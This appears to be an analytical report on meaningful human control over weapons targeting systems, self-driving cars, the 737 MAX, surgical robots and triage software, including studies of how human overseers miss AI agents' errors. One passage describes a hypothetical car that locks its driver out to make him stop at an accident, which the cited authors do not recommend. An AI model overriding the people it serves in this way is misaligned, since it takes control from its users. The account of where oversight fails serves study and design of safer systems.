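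These facts support the view in the title of legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). People cut the staff, set the pace and left the databases unconnected. But the officer who approved the strike may have had no meaningful control over whether the missiles hit a school, because everything on the screen could have described a military base.

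The Yeshiva World reports that Palantir and the military have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. More automation could increase human control here, since a commander who learns of a playground can cancel a strike. But analysts may check less if they expect the software to catch every mistake, and Maven still cannot correct the main database.

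Steven Feldstein, a former US official, argues in O'Connor's article that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes will win the war. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the targeting process may respond well to a proximal reason, the wish to hit the next target, but hardly at all to the distal reason for fighting.

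### Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch

Many of the small explosive drones in Ukraine divide the work the other way round. A pilot flies the drone by video and picks out a target, such as a truck. Hills and jamming often cut the radio link when the drone is close to the ground, and an ordinary drone then usually misses. On newer models, the pilot marks the truck on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it without further help.

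Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

The drone flies the last 500 metres on its own, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot's information is therefore much more recent than that of a commander who launches a two-hour search. The ICRC would not count the drone as an autonomous weapon system, since it only follows a target that somebody has already defined. Its main weakness is that the software may lose the truck behind smoke and lock on to an ambulance instead, and the pilot could not correct it with the link down.

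Ukrainian manufacturers say they leave the choice of target to people partly because the software is not good enough to make it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the drone developer Matviyuk says automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts.

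Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for the article said that an operator makes the final decision to strike. Their answers are better evidence of what the companies want to sell than of what each unit does at the front. Heller, after all, counts attacks by autonomous weapons on both sides of this war. The companies' practical reason for keeping a pilot would disappear if target recognition improved. Anyone who thinks a person should choose the target even then will need a moral or legal reason.

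### Four verdicts on each system

The definitions give these results. The verdicts on Lavender depend on whose account is right, so the table follows the officers'.

| System | Autonomous as a property? | Autonomous from its operator? | Tracking condition | Tracing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes: it can select and fire | In classifying aircraft, and in firing when in automatic mode | Failed for two friendly aircraft | Perhaps met: exercises had exposed the identification fault |
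| Lavender, Gaza | Not as a weapon: it cannot fire | Largely, in naming people | Failed: the check was mostly for sex | Probably met: the army knew the error rate |
| Maven, Iran | Not as a weapon: it cannot fire | Partly, in vetting targets; how far is disputed | Failed at Minab | Met if officials dismissed warnings; otherwise doubtful |
| Self-guiding drone, Ukraine | In steering, not in selecting | For the last seconds of flight | Met if the pilot sees clearly and the lock holds | Met if the pilot knows how the lock can fail |

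The tracking condition allows for some errors, so a single mistake does not show that a system fails it. But the fault at Minab was systematic. The United States attacked a school, and would also have attacked the building if it had been a barracks, because the records it relied on were not updated when the building changed. The same would have happened at any other site with an outdated entry that nobody rechecked.

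Tracing is harder to judge. Erfan reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence ...", while some military staff were apparently counting on its software to find those deficiencies. If so, each side thought the check was the other's job. This closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of a responsibility gap, in which the people who understand a system are not the ones who feel responsible for it. If CNN's sources are right, however, there was no such gap, because the officials who dismissed the alerts knew enough to be blamed.

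According to the officers' account, the use of Lavender met the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. Somebody used the list knowing that about one name in ten was wrong and can be blamed for it, but this did not protect the people wrongly named.

How autonomous a weapon is therefore does not determine how much control people have over it. A pilot who has just looked at the truck controls what the Ukrainian drone hits, even though nobody steers it at the end of its attack. Lavender and Maven cannot fire a shot, but the people who approved their targets may have had no independent way of telling a militant from his neighbour or a base from a school. Even if Bächle and Bareis are right that fully autonomous weapons beyond all human control are largely a conceptual possibility rather than a military reality, armies can lose control with much simpler machines.

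The separation is not complete. The Patriot's automatic classification helped take judgement away from its crews, and a drone that chose which trucks to attack would take it away from the pilot. The comparison is also between well-documented disasters and manufacturers' descriptions of their own products, so it cannot show that self-guiding drones kill fewer civilians than recommendation systems do.

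Bode and Watts's conditions predict the outcomes better than the degree of autonomy does. The Patriot crews, and apparently the officers who approved the Minab strike, had no source of information free of the system's mistake, and the pace left them little chance to look for one. A treaty on autonomous weapons that used the broad definition would cover the Patriot but not the two systems that only recommend targets. A rule that a human must approve every attack would not have saved the school either, since humans already approved every attack, according to the Pentagon.

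## Human control of cars, aircraft and surgical robots

When people lose control of a car, it is often because nobody noticed a danger in time, or because the person who noticed it could not do anything about it. It is seldom because they disagreed about the car's aim, since nobody involved wants a crash.

American policy has also treated cars differently from weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, contrast the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which calls for human judgement over the use of force, with a 2018 transport department framework that dropped the assumption that a car needs a human driver. They distinguish direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how much a machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control, which is most of the control people have over a driverless car, concerns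 how far they can trust the machine's performance.

### The SAE levels and what they leave out

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
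| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The "certain conditions" are the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its makers designed it. A vehicle's level does not depend on the size of this domain. A shuttle that can only circle one car park may be at Level 4, while a car that can follow almost any motorway under supervision is at Level 2.

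The levels also specify what the driver must do, but not whether people can do it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, an ability its maker advertises. The driver must still stay alert throughout, but the car's ability, the advertising and the lack of any check on the driver all encourage inattention. The paper calls the car "conditionally automated", which is SAE's name for Level 3, but constant supervision is the driver's duty at Level 2.

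An automation level can also describe what engineers hope to build rather than what people are doing on the road. In 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) classes the car as Level 4 by intent, although its operator had to watch the road as a Level 2 driver does.

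### Cars that switch between human and machine driving

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) analyses "dual-mode" cars, which a person can drive or hand over to software. It begins with the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into three tasks: strategic planning (deciding where to go), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control (moment-to-moment use of the wheel and pedals).

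Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that controlling a car requires more than having it respond to the driver in any one of these tasks. Otherwise, somebody who had only typed in a destination would count as in control, even without understanding how the car would get there. The software would count as a controller too, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

They apply the tracking condition to the fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, in that it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his more distal plan to arrive safely, because its sensors missed the lorry. It had also warned him several times to take the wheel, and when he did not, it carried on instead of slowing down and stopping at the roadside. Tesla replied that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly.

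Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can give people more meaningful control, and that more human intervention does not always do so. A train or taxi passenger chooses a destination, leaves the driving to others, and normally arrives. A driver on standby can in principle correct every movement of the car, but the plan to arrive safely may fail because the driver expects the car to handle a situation that the automation is designed to leave to the driver.

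If a dual-mode car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, and its standby driver catches nine mistakes in ten, it will crash about once in 10,000 trips. If a fully automated car makes a dangerous mistake only once in 100,000 trips, its passenger can be much more confident of arriving, even if the car has no brake pedal.

However, giving that passenger a brake pedal would not reduce their control. A standby driver is worse off only when the car's safety depends on the driver being ready to act. The comparison also assumes that the automated car is that reliable, which its passenger cannot check. If nobody at the company or the regulator can check it either, the car fails the tracing condition.

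Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also imagine John, who is on his way home when his car reaches an accident. He grabs the wheel to drive past, but the car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to help. It is responding to a legal duty to rescue, which they treat as more distal than John's plan to go home. They do not recommend that cars behave like this. The car may be under meaningful human control, but by the legislators, not John. A rule that requires "human control" of cars should therefore specify whose control.

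### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a modified Volvo on a mapped route through Tempe. Software did all the driving, while an operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crossing. The NTSB used the car's records and cameras to reconstruct what happened:

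| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car was doing 44 mph; the operator had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | A vehicle moving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
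| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | A bicycle moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | It was too late to steer around; the software suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 | A bicycle in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
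| 0.02 | A bicycle in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not track her steady movement towards the car's lane. It was also not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

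Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

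Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

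The car therefore failed the tracking condition. It would have had similar trouble with anyone who crossed the road away from a crossing and whom it could not consistently recognise as a pedestrian, although everybody involved had a strong reason not to hit such people.

### Who was responsible in Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, on which a television show was streaming. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to start responding and prevent the crash. (Her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).)

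The NTSB also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency". People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the same route 73 times. The research partly excuses a driver whose attention wanders, but it is a much weaker excuse for one who streams a show.

Uber could have expected a crash like this. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, although it rarely checked its in-car videos. About five months before the crash, it went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars but gave the remaining person more to do. It had no safety division. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians who cross the road outside crossings, yet its software did not account for such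 pedestrians, even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Regulators had left these decisions to the company. Arizona had a few special requirements for driverless tests but none for tests with a person in the car, as Uber's had. The federal road safety agency invited companies to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

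Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The case only partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. The nearest person took all the criminal blame, but she could have prevented the death by doing her job.

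The operator arguably met the tracing condition, since the NTSB found that she knew how the system worked, and Uber had trained her to take over. But one trained operator was not enough to keep the car safe. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, kept Volvo's braking switched on, and changed the software to remember an object's past positions. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before impact. Most of these changes added automation, and they made the car more responsive to people's reasons.

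### Robotaxis with remote assistants

*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. By March 2026, passengers could pay for rides without a safety driver in more than 20 cities. In July, American regulators cleared the way for robotaxis with no steering wheel and eventually no brake pedal, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

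People still help these cars from a distance. Waymo, the leading American operator, has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the United States, according to Hawkins's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (2026). Others work in the Philippines. Waymo says that its assistants respond when a car requests help with an ambiguous situation, rather than watching the cars for trouble, and that the car can reject their advice (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

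Remote assistance avoids the Tempe operator's impossible task of staying alert for hours in case of a rare failure. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote assistant to help. Remote assistance is much better suited to a car that has stopped at confusing roadworks.

The safety of a car that can reject advice also depends on how well it can tell good advice from bad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned seven companies, which all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It found that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this claim. TechYes (2026) lists safety incidents related to remote agents, including one in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin, Texas.

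The companies also differ in how much delay they accept between car and assistant. At 45 mph, a car travels about ten metres in half a second, so even a short delay could be dangerous, though it would hardly matter if the car were stationary. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed how often assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on their assistants, even if they know that the cars do all their own steering and braking.

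Waymo denies that its assistants are drivers, while the safety engineer Philip Koopman says they are. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the issue is whether the robotaxi and the assistant are acceptably safe together. This is the joint-system view of Hollnagel and Woods, and it suits the case because testing the car alone will not reveal the problem if an assistant misreads a blurred picture and the car acts on the answer. The word "driver" still matters legally, because it may determine who needs a licence and whom the police can charge.

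### Leveson's accident model

Airliners have had automation for much longer than cars, and investigators have had to explain accidents in which no single part broke. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed a systems-theoretic model to explain such accidents and set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Her model treats safety as a control problem, whereas older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. Engineers and managers set safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when the system does not enforce them. This can happen even when every component works as specified.

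The controllers form a hierarchy. A legislature controls a regulator, which controls a manufacturer, and so on down to pilots, software and the moving parts of the aircraft. Each controller takes control actions, receives feedback, and has a model of what it controls. A pilot's model is mental, while a program's model may be a few stored variables. Control can fail because an action is missing or wrong, feedback is late or false, or the model no longer matches the aircraft.

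Analysts can also use the model before anything goes wrong. They identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw the hierarchy of controllers. For each control action, they then ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that could make each of these dangerous cases happen. For the Tempe car, they might ask when it would be dangerous not to brake, which would lead them to the one-second delay.

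### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had a program called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines could push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow, but on both flights the sensor reading was wrong.

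| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Push the nose down | One of the aircraft's two angle sensors | It acted repeatedly on a false reading |
| Pilots | Raise the nose; cut power to the tail motor | Several confusing warnings, none of which named MCAS | They could not identify the problem or correct it in time |
| Boeing | Design the aircraft; write manuals and training | Simulator tests; reports from airlines | It relied on pilots to react within seconds and left MCAS out of the manual |
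| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Certify or ground the aircraft | Analyses done largely by Boeing; the first crash | It approved MCAS without fully understanding it and let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash |

MCAS was a very simple program that followed a fixed rule, and it would hardly count as autonomous on most engineers' scales. But it could move the tail without the pilots' consent, and it could start again a few seconds after they had corrected it. The Lion Air captain corrected it more than 20 times. The pilots had their hands on the controls, and the aircraft responded each time to their proximal intention to raise the nose, but they could not keep it in the air.

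The Ethiopian crew knew more because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut power to the tail motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. They apparently restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In terms of requisite variety, the crew had no response left that worked at that speed.

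### What the model adds, and what it cannot decide

An analysis of tracking would show that MCAS did not respond to the pilots' plan to land safely. Leveson's model helps explain why by identifying the false reading, the missing second sensor check and the lack of a clear warning. It also makes tracing more practical, because investigators can ask what information reached each person and whether it arrived in time to be useful, as well as whether anybody was in a position to understand the aircraft.

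The model does not ensure that anyone acts on the answers. Boeing already had some of the feedback it needed. A 2020 investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing employee had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, although Boeing's safety case was based on a response time of about four seconds.

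Leveson's model is an incomplete account of responsibility, partly by design. She wants investigators to find out why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, because blame discourages people from reporting problems. A diagram of controllers treats a sensor, a pilot and a regulator in the same way, though only the pilot and the people at the regulator can deserve blame. It also shows the same missing feedback whether somebody forgot to pass on information, did not realise it was important, or lied.

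That difference mattered for the 737 MAX. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them, the only individual to stand trial. To judge the pilots, we need to know what they knew, what they intended and what their roles required. We cannot infer these things from the fact that the FAA was poorly informed. Tracing addresses at least some of them. It therefore works best to use Leveson's model first, to find the points where control failed, and then a theory of responsibility, to judge the people at each point.

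### Surgical robots

Surgery has its own scale. Fanny Ficuciello and co-authors discuss it in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), where they argue that the human control a robot needs depends on its level of autonomy. In outline, the levels are:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Performs the whole operation |
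| 1 | Guides or restricts movements, for example to keep a tool away from an artery | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task, watches and can stop it |
| 3 | Proposes ways to carry out a task, then performs one | Selects or approves a plan and supervises |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

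Hospitals commonly use robots at the lowest levels of autonomy, and researchers have tested more autonomous ones. In 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, with no surgeon guiding its tools. At Level 3, a surgeon who approves plans all day may stop examining them, just as Sharkey fears officers who approve targets will. But a surgeon can often pause the robot for a minute to look more closely, which neither the Patriot crews nor the Tempe operator could do. Emergencies such as a bleeding artery leave less time, so a surgeon who supervises a robot must stay skilled enough to take over by hand. Unlike Elaine Herzberg, the patient can also ask beforehand how much the robot will do and refuse the operation.

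## Turning the definitions into design requirements and tests

A patient can get a fairly exact answer about how much of an operation a surgical robot will do, but probably not about whether anyone has meaningful control over it, because the tracking and tracing conditions do not specify what an inspector should look at. Several researchers have tried to turn these philosophical conditions into requirements that somebody can check.

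Suppose a hospital buys triage software for its emergency department. The software reads each new patient's symptoms, age, pulse, blood pressure and medical history, and recommends a priority from one (treat at once) to five (can wait for hours). A nurse accepts or changes the recommendation, and doctors see patients in order of priority.

### Four properties and four tests

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from the two conditions. One is that the system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays within it. This domain covers how people ought to use the system as well as the conditions in which it can work. A hammer can drive nails or injure people, but people ought to use it only to drive nails. The triage software might be able to rank patients by insurance status, but the hospital could exclude that use from the domain.

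Another property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. If the nurses take priority two to mean "within ten minutes", but the software was trained on data from a hospital where it meant "within thirty minutes", patients may wait too long even though nobody has made an obvious mistake.

People also need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. A nurse who may overrule the software but has only ten seconds per patient has more authority than ability.

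The last property requires explicit links between the machine's actions and people who know they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of that responsibility at the time. An investigator should also be able to identify the human decisions behind any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, since people must record their decisions.

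They do not supply tests, because these depend on the system. The hospital might use the following:

| Property | Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral domain | The software ranks only adults and ignores insurance status | Enter 300 children's records, then 300 pairs of adult records that differ only in insurance | It refuses every child and gives both records in each pair the same priority |
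| Compatible representations | Nurses know where the software tends to go wrong | Show each nurse 40 recommendations, 20 of them for kinds of case it handles badly, and ask which to distrust | Each nurse picks out at least 18 of the 20 and no more than four others |
| Ability and authority | Nurses can correct a wrong priority in time, without asking permission | Plant 100 wrong recommendations among 2,000 in simulated busy shifts | Nurses correct at least 90 in time, and at least halve the total number of wrong priorities |
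| Links to people | Somebody knowingly answers for each important choice | Have an outsider investigate 20 past cases | In each case, the outsider finds who approved the software's rules and who accepted its advice, and both can explain what they answer for |

The hospital would have to justify these pass marks, since they don't follow from any theory. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each property as a matter of degree and say that deciding how much is enough requires close study of the setting. In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee such control.

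The number of trials matters as much as the pass mark. If a nurse catches all of 20 planted errors, her long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, she would have to catch about 300 in a row.

Counting only the errors that nurses catch would also be misleading, because nurses can change correct priorities. Suppose they correct 90 of the 100 planted errors but wrongly change 120 of the other 1,900 recommendations. Patients would then have 130 wrong priorities, more than the 100 they would have had if nobody had checked the software. The hospital should also give more weight to a heart attack ranked too low than to a sprained ankle ranked too high.

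### Principles for the whole organisation

These tests mostly concern the nurse and the software. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes in more of the organisation. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare and drew nine principles from it. Two of them are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. The others ask designers to:

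- distinguish people close to the machine's operation from more distant ones, such as regulators
- examine the whole system and how its parts interact
- apply the idea both when designing a system and when evaluating it
- keep improving the machine and its users
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make clear how people and machines share control
- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not cause a disaster

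In the hospital, this would involve the software company, the managers who decide how many nurses are on duty, the people who train the nurses, and patients. If nurses overrule the software about abdominal pain every week, somebody should have the job of noticing and telling the company. For redundancy, another nurse could reassess everyone in the waiting room every half hour. If each nurse misses 20% of errors independently, together they miss 4%. If the second nurse merely rereads the software's recommendation, they may still miss nearly 20%, much as reviewers with the same faulty databases all missed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

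Calvert's framework is better for finding people whom a narrower test would miss than for deciding whether a system passes. He concedes that the tracking condition is harder to capture, because people must define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. His principle of continual improvement also complicates testing, because he counts a machine's own learning as a way to improve control. If the triage software changes after the nurses have learned its weaknesses, their test results no longer apply. The hospital would have to repeat the tests after every significant update.

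### Reserving moral decisions for people

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose a simpler rule. People must be able to make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so. Machines may carry out those decisions but may not make any.

A guided torpedo satisfies the rule because a person chose the target before launch. An uncrewed boat with orders to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear because it has some freedom to interpret the order. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine really has.

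They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety or privacy. Every triage priority affects somebody's safety, so it counts as a moral decision. If the hospital's doctors decide in advance that chest pain with low blood pressure always gets priority one, the software only carries out their decision. But if the software learned from past cases how to weigh a patient's age against their pain, nobody chose that weighting beforehand, so the nurse has to make the decision.

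Van Diggelen and colleagues allow machines to support people in moral tasks, for example by predicting risks, but they also write that the rule excludes "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". A recommendation that a nurse accepts influences the outcome, so the rule forbids the learned triage software if read strictly. A loose reading would let nurses accept every recommendation. To apply the rule, the hospital would need to know whether its nurses really decide, and the planted errors test this.

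The rule doesn't specify when people make their decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend deciding as much as possible in advance while still letting people make late changes. The doctors could set firm rules for the clearest emergencies, and the nurse could still raise the priority of someone who suddenly turns pale.

To evaluate a team of people and machines, they suggest three measures: how much control people feel they have, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they afterwards consider the team's decisions ethically appropriate. They invited eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, accompanied by an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Some said they wanted control without having to approve many of the robot's actions, and that they felt less in control when it was out of sight and they could not tell what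 it was doing. At a workshop a week later, participants said human perception and judgement would remain critical for triage of the wounded.

This early design exercise involved very few people. It gave the designers useful requirements, such as showing soldiers where the robot is, but did not measure whether the soldiers would have caught the robot's mistakes.

### How many errors people catch

Researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard contrary evidence, in aviation long before hospitals used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a well-known medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings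 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. On that reading, correct advice would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 91%. Software that is usually correct may therefore save lives across a hospital, yet lead to worse care for the patients it is wrong about than unaided nurses would have given.

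In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice improved performance in general. Time pressure did not make people give in to wrong advice more often, though the paper notes that the way the experiment simulated time pressure may partly explain this. But time pressure seemed to make the consequences worse, because average performance fell by more than the lack of time alone would explain. For triage, this is a reason to record how far each wrong priority is from the right one, as well as how many priorities are wrong.

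The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a nurse can accept a priority with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, the hospital should expect more wrong priorities to go uncorrected, although the paragraph would help an investigator later.

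Researchers have recently found similar problems when people review long sequences of actions by AI agents. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies and found that people missed small but important errors when a display listed every step the agent had taken. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were also confident while missing defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

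*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted who caught which errors when a person worked with a leading AI agent and several subordinate ones. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. These figures do not show what the person would have caught alone, because the leading agent caught many of the errors. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person was good at noticing when a graph made no scientific sense. The leading agent also corrected the person, who had said that no data existed when the files were already on the disk.

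Figures for very reliable machines are harder to find, though these machines may be the hardest to oversee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that organisations use AI only where it is very good at a task, which makes its remaining errors difficult to detect. Dratsch's experiment cannot confirm this, since 30% of the suggestions in its main part were wrong, far more than a hospital should tolerate. A nurse who encounters one error in 500 patients might be less alert than those radiologists, or the error might stand out more.

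A machine's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agents while they work. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, since Grunde-McLaughlin's participants could see the agent's steps and still missed errors. None of these experiments involved triage, so the hospital would have to run its own.

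### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for triage of emergency patients (the full list is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The main provision, Article 14, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

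The company must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The company can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the user organisation to put in place, or both. Because people must be able to oversee the system during use, limits set beforehand would probably not be enough on their own. The Act is stricter here than the December 2025 UN draft on weapons, which could allow a munition that nobody can contact after launch.

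Article 14 therefore regulates the machine through the company that makes or sells it, while Article 26 regulates the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the overseers themselves. The triage nurse has to be able to overrule the software, but she is not answerable under these articles if she fails to do so. This is reasonable, because such a duty could make her a moral crumple zone if the hospital gave her too little time.

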